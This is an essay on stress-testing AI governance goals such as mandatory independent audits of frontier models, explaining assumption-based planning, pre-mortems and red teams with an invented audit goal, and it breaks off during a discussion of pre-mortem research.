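# Stress-testing AI strategy goals: assumption-based planning, pre-mortems and red teams

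## What an AI strategy goal is, and three ways to test one

An AI strategy goal is a nearer-term aim, such as a law, an institution or a commitment by companies, that people pursue because they expect it to make the arrival of advanced AI safer. Governments, companies and campaigners choose such goals because "make AI safe" is too large and too distant to work on directly, but these goals sometimes don't lead to safer AI. Assumption-based planning, pre-mortems and red teams are three methods for finding the weak points of a plan before events expose them. All three come from outside AI, mostly from military planning and project management.

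The closest established term is "intermediate goal". *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance*, from the think tank Rethink Priorities, defines one as more specific than "reduce existential AI accident risk" but less specific than a particular intervention. Its example from global health is developing a cheaper malaria vaccine. Paying for one laboratory's vaccine trial would be an intervention. In October and November 2022, the researchers asked 229 people with relevant knowledge about 53 such goals, and 107 replied. ChatGPT came out just afterwards, and one of the researchers later warned that readers might find odd omissions in the list.

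More recent examples are easy to find, and many concern outside audits of companies that build frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day:

- A law. In July 2026 Illinois enacted Senate Bill 315. Under it, frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must pay an independent third party for an annual compliance audit, starting in January 2028. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), California and New York have nothing equivalent.
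- A bill. The FRONTIER Act, before Congress in 2026, would create a similar annual audit nationally. The very largest developers would also have to retain a licensed outside verifier for ongoing assessment, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).
- An institution. In June 2026 OpenAI proposed a stronger Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body that evaluates AI models. The proposal was one of three in a blueprint that the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines.
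- A commitment. In December 2026 six companies, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among them, agreed with the White House to hire external auditors by the end of the month. The pledge is voluntary, and as Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reported, it sets no date by which the auditors must finish their work.

### Why such goals are hard to judge

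A city can judge whether speed cameras save lives by looking at other cities, but nobody has a comparable record for laws on frontier AI, because the systems are new and keep changing. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) draw lessons from financial auditors, penetration testers and product-testing laboratories, all of whom handle companies' secrets under contract. These precedents help with questions of access and independence, but less with the pace of change. Brundage and colleagues also warn that an audit finding about an AI system may become misleading within days or weeks. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko (2026) writes that systems across the field are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them.

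Feedback also comes late, if at all. The Illinois law's audit requirement starts eighteen months after the law's signing. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors aim to prevent incidents that kill or seriously injure at least 50 people or destroy at least $1 billion of property, and such incidents should be rare even if the bill does nothing. If the bill passes and 2029 goes by without one, that could mean either that the audits worked or that there was nothing to prevent.

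Experts also disagree. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) finds "little agreement around key risks and how they might arise", and Rethink Priorities ran its survey because it saw a shortage of strategic clarity. However, when Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, in *New Survey*, polled 51 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society, they found overwhelming support for a whole set of safety practices, including third-party audits of models. Experts who support audits may still disagree about what auditors should look for or what would follow from a bad report, so a survey about practices can find a consensus that doesn't extend to how those practices would work.

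So planners can't wait for results or simply defer to the experts, but they can look for flaws in the plan themselves while it is still easy to change.

### Three methods

RAND, a nonprofit research organisation, developed assumption-based planning for the US Army around 1990. In an exercise called Army 21, the Army was trying to work out its doctrine up to 30 years ahead. Its planners extrapolated trends to a most likely future and planned for that, but then the Soviet bloc collapsed. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) explains that in very uncertain times no single future is very likely, so a plan built for one runs a serious risk of being wrong. Assumption-based planning starts from the plan instead. It defines an assumption as an assertion about some characteristic of the future that underlies what an organisation does or plans to do. Planners ask what must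 be true for the plan to work, and which of those things could plausibly stop being true. The method has five steps, which run from finding those assumptions to preparing for their failure.

The pre-mortem comes from Gary Klein, a psychologist who studies how people make decisions. He described it in a short magazine article, *Performing a Project Premortem* (Klein, 2007), but had already been using it for some time. McDermott (2023), who joined Klein's company as a new graduate, remembers him running one at a project kickoff about twenty years before. Klein argued that projects fail partly because people who can see trouble coming don't like to mention it while everyone else is enthusiastic. In a pre-mortem, the leader announces that the project has already failed, and the team has to explain what did go wrong. Klein contrasts this with the usual practice of asking what might go wrong. Because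 the exercise assumes failure, people can name flaws without being disloyal.

Red teams are older. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the colour to a Prussian war game of 1812, in which blue pieces stood for Prussia and red ones for the enemy. RAND's Cold War simulations used red for the Soviet Union. Intelligence failures then led governments to make the practice permanent. After the surprise attack of 1973, Israel set up a unit to argue the opposite case, and the United States created formal red teams after the attacks of September 2001. *Wargaming and red teaming* (Modern Civil Service, 2023) describes a British office that has independent critics review defence strategies before anyone implements them.

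In common usage, a red team either challenges an organisation's plans and assumptions or plays its adversary. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Red Teaming Handbook* (2021) uses the name only for the first group and calls the second a "red cell", though it acknowledges that people often confuse the two. Both groups ask how a determined critic or opponent would defeat the plan. For an audit law, that opponent could be an ordinary company with good lawyers and a launch date to meet.

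### Red-teaming a plan and red-teaming a model

In AI, "red-teaming" usually refers instead to trying to make a model misbehave, for instance by getting a chatbot to give instructions for a weapon or leak private data. Majumdar and colleagues' working definition of this practice is structured testing to find flaws and vulnerabilities in AI systems. They think the field has lost something by narrowing the term, because red-teaming began as a way to challenge a project's premises before anyone built it, and companies now mostly test existing systems.

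This looseness causes confusion in policy discussions. *Exploring red teaming to identify new and emerging risks* (Hicks, Guest and colleagues, 2023) summarises a workshop held to inform the UK government, where participants wanted a shared vocabulary as a first step. The paper also concludes that model red-teaming is not a governance mechanism in itself and is weak at finding unknown risks.

Both activities can apply to a single policy. Under an audit rule, an auditor might well red-team a model to see whether it will help with a cyberattack. Somebody else could red-team the rule itself by asking how a developer might satisfy the auditor and still release a dangerous model. A perfect score on the first exercise wouldn't show whether the rule could be evaded this way. From here on, "red team" means people who attack a plan or play its opponents, unless otherwise noted.

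### Stress-testing is not forecasting

Someone stress-testing a plan asks how it could fail, and can do that without estimating how likely each future is, as a forecaster would. James Dewar, who led the RAND work, writes in his 2002 book *Assumption-Based Planning* that how likely a plan is to succeed "does not drive" the method. The events that planners set against their assumptions need only be plausible, and Dewar and colleagues write in the 1993 report that "these are not predictions". When planners prepare for a failure, the method has them treat it as certain even though it is only plausible. In a pre-mortem, they treat the failure of the whole plan as certain.

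A forecaster might give a bill that would make audits compulsory a 30% chance of passing by 2028, which would help people decide where to spend their time. A red team might assume that the bill passes easily, then show that developers could get round it by keeping their best models for internal use. That finding would matter whether the bill's chance of passing was 30% or 90%.

The separation isn't complete, because calling an event "plausible" is already a rough judgment of probability. Someone has to make that judgment to rule out remote events such as meteorite strikes. Dewar and colleagues accept that forecasts help in working out what could go wrong, and that ordinary trend-based planning is a good foundation when the most likely future has, say, a 50% chance or better. A stress test can't rank goals, however. Finding ten ways for one goal to fail doesn't make it worse than a goal with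 three, since the ten may all be remote and the people who found three may not have searched thoroughly.

### An example goal

One goal, invented as an illustration, serves to show each method at work:

> By 2028, no frontier AI model is released before an independent auditor has examined it.

This goal resembles the real proposals above but matches none of them. The audits in Illinois and in the FRONTIER Act are annual and concern a company's compliance, whereas this goal requires an examination for every release. Its scope is narrower than some experts want. Brundage and colleagues argue that auditors should look at the whole organisation, including models it uses internally and never releases.

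The wording is also vague, as short statements of goals tend to be. "Frontier" might mean a model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, the FRONTIER Act's threshold, or one whose performance is no more than a year behind the best, the definition Brundage and colleagues prefer. "Examined" could mean almost anything. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance. The first is the best of current practice. The second is their near-term target for the leading developers, and involves more access to non-public information and less reliance on the company's own statements. At the fourth, an audit could rule out serious deception by the company. As of January 2026, they judged the top two levels not yet feasible.

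The goal is a good one to test because it sounds so reasonable. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* (2026) reported that OpenAI itself supports parts of the FRONTIER Act, and a plan with such broad support may get little hostile scrutiny. Yet the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly built system of outside assessment could do more to protect AI companies than people. If that is right, achieving the goal exactly as written could leave the public worse off.

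### What counts as a successful test

A stress test succeeds when it finds a real weakness that the planners had missed and leads them to improve the plan. A long list of objections that everyone already knew about doesn't meet that standard, and neither does a brilliant objection that nobody acts on. Majumdar and colleagues make much the same point about red-teaming, which they say becomes "merely a performative exercise" without a process for turning findings into fixes.

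One of Klein's stories meets the standard about as well as a story can. A team was preparing to give advanced algorithms to military air-campaign planners. During the pre-mortem, a man who had been silent throughout the long kickoff meeting pointed out that one algorithm would take hours to run on the laptops in the field. The developers already had a faster shortcut but had been reluctant to mention it. The team switched to the shortcut, and by Klein's account the project was highly successful.

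Dewar's cases are less clear-cut. In late 2000 his team told a manufacturing company's head of planning that the company's plans seemed to assume the economic boom would continue. He was taken aback, and agreed that they should think through a downturn, but the market turned before they had fully done so. The case meets the first half of the standard and at best partly meets the second. In 1987 the team had found a hidden assumption in proposed Army doctrine, that the United States would keep its lead in sophisticated long-range weapons, and the Army changed the doctrine to address it. The assumption could have failed, so the weakness was real in that sense, but the lead held, and nothing that happened afterwards shows whether the revised doctrine was better than the old one.

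These anecdotes come from the inventors themselves, and it is hard for any anecdote to establish the "for the better" part. Dewar and colleagues concede that watching a single plan over time cannot prove a planning method's worth without a competing plan running in parallel, and governments rarely run two AI policies side by side to compare them. The RAND team settled for asking whether planners find the method useful, which is a much weaker test because people can find an exercise useful and still leave the plan unchanged.

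## How assumption-based planning works

A team using assumption-based planning lists the beliefs about the future that its plan depends on, then picks out the ones that matter most and could plausibly fail. It sets signposts to watch those beliefs, acts to influence whether they hold, and prepares in case they fail. Dewar and colleagues set out these five steps in 1993. Dewar's 2002 book keeps the steps, adds some new vocabulary, and includes a chapter of techniques for each.

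Only the first two steps have to be done in order. The other three each depend on the list of vulnerable assumptions but not on one another, so planners can do them in any order or at the same time. Dewar and colleagues suggest that a leader with a strong vision may want to stop after the first two steps, with only the assumptions and their weaknesses, while an organisation that plans by consensus is better off completing all five.

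### Finding the assumptions

In assumption-based planning, an assumption can be a fact or a judgment, and it can be true or false. Dewar and colleagues at RAND count "The Iraqi army has 3,304 tanks" as an assumption because, although it looks like a fact, someone arrived at the number indirectly. They deliberately left truth out of the definition because people can hold a judgment for so long that they treat it as a fact. The team thought those judgments were the most likely to cause serious trouble.

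Some assumptions are explicit, either because a superior ordered them ("assume there will still be a NATO in 20 years") or because the planners chose them. Others are implicit. Planners may never have noticed them, or may have noticed and kept quiet. For example, the Army doctrine that the team studied depended on there still being a separate US Army in 15 years, an assumption that an Army planner would be unlikely to raise for debate.

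Assumptions are easiest to find when a plan links them to actions with a "therefore": the world will be like this, therefore we plan to do that. Few plans state this link. When it is missing, Dewar and colleagues look for statements of what the organisation "will" do and ask what each one implies about the world. Statements that express a choice are the most useful. For example, "We will stress offensive operations" means giving up some emphasis on defence, so the planners presumably expect a world that rewards offence. "We will produce the highest quality soldiers" reveals almost nothing about their assumptions, because no army would choose the opposite.

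Lessonist's *Assumption-Based Planning by James A. Dewar A Tool for Reducing Avoidable Surprises* (2026), a summary of the book, suggests searching the plan for "must" as well as "will". "Will" points to what planners believe about the world, and "must" to what they believe about their own capabilities and constraints. The reader then checks the plan's logic by trying to match every action to a belief. For example, a budget for a new factory matches a belief that demand will rise. An expensive action that matches no stated belief probably rests on an unstated one.

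The example goal, that by 2028 no frontier AI model is released before an independent auditor has examined it, contains neither "will" nor "must", but its wording reflects choices that depend on assumptions. Requiring the examination before release, rather than before a company starts using the model internally, makes sense if the danger begins at release. Choosing an independent auditor over a government inspector makes sense if enough competent auditors exist. The examination is useful only if developers give real access, and the goal can cover every frontier model only if the rule applies to every leading developer.

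Showing that a plan rests on an implicit assumption takes more work, because the planners may well deny it. Dewar and colleagues gather evidence by noting each place where the plan relies on the assumption, working out how the plan would suffer without it, and looking for any discussion of what to do in that case. Speeches, testimony, earlier studies and remarks in meetings can also provide evidence. Dewar's 2002 book also recommends showing the list to a newcomer and explaining that these are all the load-bearing assumptions the planners could think of. The newcomer will often add one so obvious that nobody had written it down, and Dewar reports that some of the most critical assumptions are found this way.

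In the Army case, the team read the documents behind AirLand Battle-Future, a draft doctrine, up to a cut-off of September 1990, and then discussed their findings with the people who had written the doctrine. Together they agreed on 23 assumptions, 15 explicit and eight implicit. Many were bland, such as that the Army would conduct joint operations with the other services. But two of the implicit ones were that the United States would have at least rough parity with any enemy in long-range weapons, and that its own long-range weapons would be militarily effective.

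This is probably the same discovery that Dewar's book dates to 1987, though in the book the assumption is that the United States would keep its *lead* in such weapons. That assumes much more than rough parity, so a rival could make it false sooner. The two versions may come from successive rounds of the same project, which ran for several years.

### Choosing the ones that matter

Two dozen assumptions are too many to prepare for, and most don't need preparation. The second step keeps only those that are both load-bearing and vulnerable.

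An assumption is load-bearing if its negation would lead to significant changes in the plan. The 1993 report called such assumptions "important", and "load-bearing" is the 2002 term. The draft doctrine assumed that the Army would fight alongside other nations' forces, and the Army had spent a great deal preparing to do so. That made the assumption important in the everyday sense, but it wasn't load-bearing, because the Army's operations would stay the same if it fought alone on some occasion. The doctrine would be in serious trouble, however, if the Army's long-range weapons didn't work, so the assumption that they would work was load-bearing.

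An assumption is vulnerable if some plausible event could make it false within the planning period. The period matters because every assumption is vulnerable given unlimited time. Planners therefore need a list of plausible changes. Dewar and colleagues warn that planners can miss some by underestimating how fast things can change, or by dismissing a change as irrelevant, as Swiss watchmakers did when they made the first digital watch and considered it a curiosity.

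For the Army, the team used a Delphi exercise, which collects expert opinion in written rounds so that no single voice dominates. They asked 16 people at RAND, nearly half of them serving officers, to imagine waking from a 30-year sleep. Participants could ask ten yes-or-no questions about the new world before guessing the Army's role and doctrine. The team wanted the questions rather than the guesses, because someone who asks whether projectile weapons still dominate the battlefield evidently thinks they might not.

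Fourteen people finished all three rounds. The team then matched their questions against the 23 assumptions and kept four pairs. They paired a question about whether any nation's forces now threatened the United States with the assumption of parity, and one about technological breakthroughs with the assumption that long-range weapons would work. Dewar and colleagues admit that they had no systematic procedure for the matching and relied on hard thinking. They also note that outsiders may do this step better than insiders. Imagining what could break the assumptions mostly takes broad knowledge, while finding them takes close knowledge of the organisation.

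### Watching, shaping and hedging

In a 2012 review of planning under uncertainty for RAND, Paul Davis wants analysts to identify hedges as well as list assumptions. Some analysts would proceed once the policymaker had approved the list, but Davis calls this inadequate even when the policymaker finds every assumption reasonable. He thinks hedging is worth more than the last bit of fine-tuning for the expected case.

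A **signpost** is an event or threshold that clearly indicates a change in an assumption's vulnerability. Signposts can be hard to identify because the sign has to be both unambiguous and genuine. At a three-day Army workshop, participants explored four imagined worlds, each with one broken assumption. They easily found signposts for the world where long-range weapons had stopped working. Rivals would demonstrate technology against stealth or precision guidance, and later put it into service. The usual delay between the two gave a rough timetable. For a world where the United Nations had replaced the United States as the main keeper of global order, they found many suggestive signs but no single conclusive event.

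A **shaping action** is a step taken now to control whether an assumption holds. For the weapons, this meant spending enough on research to stay ahead of countermeasures. Shaping can also mean helping an assumption fail. The workshop's participants preferred the world in which the Army had lost its leading role in global stability and worked mostly at home, so they drew up actions to bring it about.

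A **hedging action** is a step taken now to prepare for an assumption failing. In an example from Dewar's book, a car has been acting up before an important dinner on Friday. Taking the car to the garage is shaping, while asking a neighbour today whether you could borrow theirs is hedging. Hedging takes more work because planners have to imagine the world in which the assumption has failed, make a new plan for it, and identify which parts of that plan can't wait.

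The best example of a hedge in the 1993 report comes from Royal Dutch/Shell, which used scenarios rather than assumption-based planning. When Shell was considering a multibillion-dollar gas platform in the North Atlantic, its planners worked through a future in which the Soviet Union opened up and sold cheap gas to Europe. Shell made an extra effort to cut the platform's cost. It also declined to buy oil companies at the premium prices its competitors were paying, and after the price of oil collapsed, it could buy reserves for half their price six months earlier.

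No organisation can take every action at once, so Dewar and colleagues give a rule for timing. If there will be enough warning before an assumption fails, planners can wait for the warning before acting. If there won't be enough warning but the action is quick, they can wait until the assumption fails. Otherwise they should consider starting now. For example, a war in which American long-range weapons didn't work would be a clear signpost, but it would come far too late, so the team concluded that some hedging should begin immediately.

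Hedging can also undermine shaping. Someone who meets a wild animal should shape the outcome by standing their ground and looking fierce. If they hedge by backing away for a head start, they may provoke an attack. Dewar and colleagues conclude that planners sometimes have to prepare hedges in secret, or delay them until the shaping is visibly failing.

### The audit goal, worked through

Here are the four assumptions behind the example goal, with the other steps filled in. The entries are illustrations, and a regulator with a budget and a legal department would write better ones.

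| Assumption | Why it is load-bearing | What could break it by 2028 | Signpost | Shaping action | Hedging action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enough competent auditors exist | Without them, releases queue up or auditors wave them through | Releases multiply faster than trained auditors; AI companies hire the auditors away | The typical wait for an auditor passes eight weeks | Pay for training now | Decide now which releases go first if auditors run short |
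| The danger begins at release | If it begins earlier, the examination comes too late | A model causes harm during a company's internal use; thieves copy it before release | A serious incident involves an unreleased model | Require developers to contain a model until its examination ends | Draft a rule that puts the examination before internal use |
| Developers give real access | Without it, auditors certify only what companies choose to show | A developer cites trade secrets, or submits a different version from the one it will sell | Auditors' logs show repeated refusals | Write minimum access into law, with penalties | Make every audit report list what the auditor couldn't check |
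| The rule reaches every leading developer | Otherwise unexamined models reach the public anyway | A foreign developer catches up; a court narrows the rule | A developer outside the rule releases a model less than a year behind the best | Negotiate matching rules with other countries | Prepare to test outside models as soon as they appear |

Unlike the other three, the assumption about release may already be false. If companies' internal use of models can already cause serious harm, the planners should change the goal rather than wait for a signpost. Brundage and colleagues argue that auditors should examine the whole organisation, including its internal models, which is in effect a plan that doesn't depend on this assumption.

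Timing matters a lot for the supply of auditors. If it takes two years to train a competent auditor, anyone who is to be ready at the start of 2028 must already be in training in December 2026. An eight-week queue would then be a clear signpost, but it would appear too late to help. Under the timing rule, planners should therefore pay for training now.

A waiver that lets a company release its model when no auditor is free could easily help cause the auditor shortage it is meant to hedge against. Companies that expect waivers have less reason to help pay for auditors, and some would benefit from a queue because it would let them skip the audit. Deciding in advance which releases go first doesn't create that incentive, since a company at the back of the queue still has to wait.

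Signposts can mislead too. Counting accredited auditors is simple, but a government under pressure to meet its deadline could accredit people who aren't competent. Waiting times would be somewhat harder to fake. Logs of refused requests depend on auditors being willing to report their own clients. An auditor who hopes to be hired again might avoid asking for anything the company would refuse, so the log would show no refusals.

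Dewar points out in his book that planning can itself introduce new assumptions. His example is a manufacturer that responds to a competitor with a novel factory and, in its enthusiasm, overlooks that the investment pays off only if interest rates stay stable. Similarly, if developers paid to train the auditors, the plan would depend on a fifth assumption, that the auditors stay independent of those developers.

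### Why multiplying the assumptions can mislead

Multiplying the probabilities of the listed assumptions gives the chance that they all hold only if they are independent, meaning that whether some of them hold has no bearing on the chances of the others. Suppose a plan depends on seven assumptions, each 90% likely to hold. The chance that all seven hold is about 48% if they are independent, but could be anything from 30% to 90% if they are not.

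To see where those bounds come from, picture 100 equally likely futures. Each assumption fails in ten of them. If all seven fail in the same ten futures, everything holds in the other 90. If no two ever fail in the same future, the failures use up 70 futures and leave 30. More generally, for assumptions with probabilities p₁ to pₙ:

max(0, p₁ + … + pₙ − (n − 1)) ≤ P(all hold) ≤ min(p₁, …, pₙ)

The chance that all of a plan's assumptions hold is no higher than the chance that the least likely one holds. It is at least 100% minus the sum of each assumption's chance of failing, or zero if that sum exceeds 100%.

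Most real plans will be somewhere in between. Suppose a change of government has a 5% chance of breaking all seven assumptions at once, and independent causes account for the rest of each one's 10% risk. Then the probability that all seven hold is about 65%. The audit goal probably has some of this overlap, since a government that lost interest in AI safety might neither pay for auditors nor punish developers who refuse access. But the more developers the rule reaches, the more auditors it needs, so meeting one of these two assumptions makes the other harder to meet. That pushes the joint probability below the product of the seven individual probabilities.

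A longer list makes the problem worse. Ten assumptions at 90% multiply to 35%, but the true probability that all ten hold could be anywhere from zero to 90%. The length of a list also depends partly on the critic's style. One critic writes "enough competent auditors exist" and gives it 90%. Another splits it into enough auditors being trained, independent and affordable, gives each part 90%, and gets 73%. The second critic may know no more about auditors than the first. To split the assumption properly, they would have to estimate how likely each part is *given that the earlier parts hold*, and those figures are often well above 90%.

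A plan's chance of success can differ from the chance that all its listed assumptions hold. A good hedge can let the plan succeed after an assumption fails, and an assumption that nobody listed can make it fail even when all the listed ones hold. Dewar and colleagues don't multiply the assumptions' probabilities together. They use rough probabilities only to shorten a list that has grown too long, ranking each assumption by its importance times its chance of failing. They advise against doing this too early, since the assumption that the Soviet threat in Europe would last once looked safe enough to cross off.

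### Too many worlds

Even without considering probabilities, planners face a problem because the number of combinations grows quickly. Each assumption can hold or fail, so n assumptions give 2ⁿ possible worlds. The four in the audit table give 16, seven would give 128, and the Army's 23 would give more than eight million. To be thorough, planners would have to prepare for all but the one world in which nothing fails, which leaves 2ⁿ − 1.

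Dewar and colleagues simply stipulate that planners take one failure at a time, which cuts the number of worlds for n assumptions from 2ⁿ − 1 to n. (Strictly, they count pairs of an assumption and something that could break it, so an assumption with two weaknesses counts twice.) Even n worlds can be too many, because it takes work to imagine each one in enough detail to plan for it. Drawing on experience in business, they suggest planning for three to six worlds at a time and leaving the rest for later planning cycles.

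Dewar and colleagues recognize that this has a drawback, because failures can reinforce one another. They allow planners to study a particular combination if someone can show that it needs special attention. For the audit goal, a likely candidate is a shortage of auditors combined with poor access. Overstretched auditors are less likely to notice that a developer has withheld something, so the two problems together could be much worse than either alone. But someone has to spot that combination first, and the method has no step for finding it.

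### Exploratory modelling

Computers let analysts examine far more combinations. In exploratory modelling, analysts build a model of the problem, run it under thousands of different conditions without deciding which are most likely, and look for the ranges of conditions in which a strategy fails. *Comparing Alternative U.S. Counterterrorism Strategies* (Aaron, Trujillo and colleagues, 2008) describes assumption-based planning as the foundation for a family of such quantitative methods.

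Davis illustrates the aim with two imaginary strategies that both succeed in the standard case planners usually consider. When two uncertain factors vary, strategy A fails across much of the range, while strategy B still has a good chance of success. Analysts can therefore judge B more robust without knowing which conditions will arise. The approach is meant for what Davis calls deep uncertainty, in which people don't know which model describes the situation, what the probabilities are, or how to value the outcomes.

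An invented example shows what this might add to the audit goal. Eight developers each release six AI models a year, which makes 48 examinations. If a team of auditors can complete eight a year, six teams are enough. If the number of releases doubles and each examination takes twice as long, there are 96 examinations, each team completes four, and the rule needs 24 teams. Neither change is far-fetched, and a planner who considered them one at a time would have prepared for only 12 teams. An exploratory model would repeat the calculation for thousands of combinations, adding factors such as staff turnover and the rule's legal reach, to find which combinations leave AI models unexamined.

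One of the proposals for bringing this to AI governance is to build an open model of the field, covering factors such as geopolitical shocks, chip supply and government responses, which policy think tanks could adapt to test their own plans. The model would be paired with signposts and prepared changes of course, much as in steps three to five. Think tanks may not have the time or inclination to use it, as is acknowledged in the proposal.

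The model itself is a harder problem. Analysts can easily count auditors, but nobody has a well-tested equation for how a company responds to an inconvenient one. Analysts can run several rival equations and see whether the answer changes, which is better than trusting one, but they can't vary a factor they never thought to include. If a model assumes that danger begins at release, even ten thousand runs would miss any danger before then.

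### Using assumptions to settle an argument

So far the method has served people who share a plan and want to protect it. It might also help people who disagree find the belief that divides them. Two officials who argue about the audit goal may both want safe releases and differ only over whether developers will give real access. They may be able to agree on what evidence would answer that narrower question.

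RAND tried assumption-based planning on a more heated subject, counterterrorism. Aaron and colleagues observed that experts and ordinary citizens both have trouble comparing counterterrorism strategies because the subject stirs up strong emotions and is deeply uncertain. They report on two sets of workshops that used the method to try to help contentious groups debate the alternatives more systematically.

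That is a different test from the Army's. A workshop could make a debate more orderly without changing anyone's preferred strategy, and an orderly debate can still end in a bad choice. The method also helps little when people disagree about values. Two people could agree on every line of the audit table and still disagree about how many months of delay a safer release is worth.

### Where the method runs out

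Dewar is unusually frank about the limits of assumption-based planning. He recalls that at a 1995 US Air Force symposium on planning methods, he was the only presenter to discuss the weaknesses of his own method. He thinks developers who leave this to others are shirking a responsibility.

The method needs an existing plan to work on. Dewar, in *Beyond ABP as a post-planning tool* (2009), calls this a "relatively narrow niche", though he sees a wider use in paying attention to assumptions while planning. The method produces signposts and actions, not a complete plan. These don't cover what to do if every assumption holds, which Dewar and colleagues leave to ordinary planning. The method also adds little in stable times, when fewer assumptions are vulnerable.

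Assumption-based planning works best on plans that are nearly ready to carry out. The RAND team learned this when they tried it on an early version of an Army modernisation programme, which ranked everything the Army might want to buy without regard to cost. The list covered almost anything that could happen, so the assumptions the team found were too general to be useful. The Army later fitted the list to a limited budget, and oversight agencies reviewed and adjusted it. The plan then reflected a much narrower idea of what would matter in future, and the team judged it ready for the method.

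This is a problem for AI strategy goals, many of which are closer to wishes than to detailed plans. The example goal is one sentence that names no budget or regulator and doesn't define "examined", so much of the audit table tests details that had to be added for the audit. Assumption-based planning is better suited to a statute such as the one in Illinois, which has a revenue threshold and a start date, than to a campaign slogan, though a statute is also harder to change.

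The results depend above all on the planners, and Dewar and colleagues accept that no method can make up for a lack of insight or care. Planners can't know when they have found every assumption, so the proposed remedy is to repeat the exercise and add to the list with each planning cycle. Leaders can also strike an assumption off the list for political reasons. The method doesn't prevent this, but it makes the deletion easier to see.

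Iley and Bil, who write from outside RAND, object in *Towards a Proposed Process to Manage Assumptions during the In-Service Phase* that assumption-based planning has no continuous review once planning is over. They study support for equipment such as ships and aircraft, which may stay in service for decades. Their objection is a little harsh, because monitoring signposts is a form of review, and Dewar and colleagues ask planners to identify who should do it. But each signpost is tied to an assumption that somebody has already listed, so monitoring it won't reveal a new one. Iley and Bil also say that the method has no explicit step for identifying causes of failure. This is less convincing, since the second step is to identify the events that could break each assumption.

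The objection about review matters more for AI than for ships. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit finding can go out of date within weeks. If so, a list of assumptions about audits may go out of date almost as quickly, and an annual planning cycle would be too slow to catch the change.

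## Pre-mortems: the procedure and the experiments

A pre-mortem usually takes an hour or less, and needs only a plan and the people who know it. Klein's 2007 article sets out the steps:

1. The leader briefs the team on the plan.
2. The leader tells everyone that the project has failed spectacularly.
3. For a few minutes, people work alone, writing down every reason they can think of for the failure. They should include the ones that they would normally think too impolite to mention.
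4. Starting with the project manager, each person reads out one reason. They keep going round, always adding something new, until the list includes everyone's reasons.
5. After the session, the project manager looks through the list for ways to strengthen the plan.

An earlier version, from Klein's book *The Power of Intuition*, uses a crystal ball script and includes more follow-up. *Pre-Mortem Analysis* (Armbruster, Moran and Shirley, 2014) summarises the procedure. The facilitator claims to see a total, embarrassing disaster in a crystal ball that is too cheap to show the cause. After combining their lists, the team addresses the two or three greatest concerns and schedules another meeting for the rest. It then reviews the list every three or four months. McDermott, who uses the exercise at the research organisation MITRE, asks people to be more specific than "budget, time, or management".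 She also adds a second round in which each person writes down what they could do to make a fiasco less likely.

In one of Klein's cases, a senior executive suggested that a research project had "failed" because the team ran out of time to prepare a business case before a corporate review. Nobody had mentioned time during the 90-minute kickoff meeting. The project manager quickly changed the plan to fit the company's decision cycle.

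### Why it might work

One explanation is that people think harder about a failure when they treat it as certain. Someone asked "what might go wrong?" can reasonably answer "probably nothing". If the team assumes the plan has failed, everyone has something to explain, and the meeting isn't spent arguing about whether the failure would happen.

The other explanation is that the exercise makes dissent safe. At a 2022 conference, Klein demonstrated how people keep criticism to themselves. He let his audience read the workshop agenda, then asked for questions or comments. Nobody spoke. When he asked who had silently questioned the agenda, hands shot up, including McDermott's. She had found the order of events odd but assumed he had a reason. In a pre-mortem, criticism is the task, so, as Klein puts it, "instead of looking like a bad teammate, you're pulling in the same direction".

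These explanations lead to different predictions. If pre-mortems work because people treat the failure as certain, a person working alone should benefit as much as a team. If they work because they make it safer to voice doubts, a person working alone should gain nothing, and the benefit should be largest where people hesitate to contradict their boss. Most of the experiments are better tests of the first explanation, because a researcher can create certainty with one sentence, while the reluctance to contradict a boss is harder to reproduce in a laboratory.

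### A pre-mortem of the audit goal

Suppose that six people drafting an audit law run a pre-mortem on the example goal of an independent audit before every frontier release. (The team and its answers are invented.) The leader first has to decide which failure to announce. "We missed the target" would probably produce a list of delays and shortages, many of which the table of assumptions already covers. So the leader says that it is January 2029, that an auditor has examined every frontier model before release, exactly as planned, and that the policy is a disgrace. Three minutes later, the lists include these reasons:

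- The auditor warned that a model was dangerous, and the company released it the next day. We required an examination but gave nobody the power to act on it.
- The company changed the model eleven times in the three months after the audit. By summer, nobody had examined the version people were using.
- The company called its launch a "research preview". Two million people had signed up before the lawyers agreed on whether that was a release.
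- The auditor tested the model by itself, but customers connected it to their email and their bank accounts.
- A popular model came out four months late, voters blamed the minister, and the minister started granting exemptions.
- After an accident, the company used its clean audit as a defence in court and won.

The team can fix some of these problems by redrafting. The new draft could let a regulator delay a release after a bad report, list the changes that require a fresh examination, and define a release by the number of outside users. The minister's exemptions are harder to fix, because a law can limit them but a later government can change the law.

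The missing power to act exposes an assumption in the plan, that somebody will respond to a bad report. This assumption is as load-bearing as any in the earlier table, which omitted it. The team found it in the pre-mortem because the leader had ruled out the easy answer that the audits never happened. The example only illustrates how a pre-mortem can help, and a careful team could have found the same gap with assumption-based planning.

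### More reasons, or better ones?

Klein writes that prospective hindsight, which means explaining a future event as though it had already happened, "increases the ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%". This is the best-known number about pre-mortems, and it comes from a 1989 study by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington, the only research that Klein's article cites.

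In a study by Mitchell and colleagues, people who imagined that an event had certainly occurred gave about 30% more reasons for it than people who considered that it might occur, according to *The premortem*, an online chapter that reviews the evidence. The researchers did not assess whether the reasons were any good. Someone who lists 13 reasons instead of 10 has produced 30% more even if the extra three are worthless. Judging whether a reason was correct would require waiting for the outcome and finding out what caused it.

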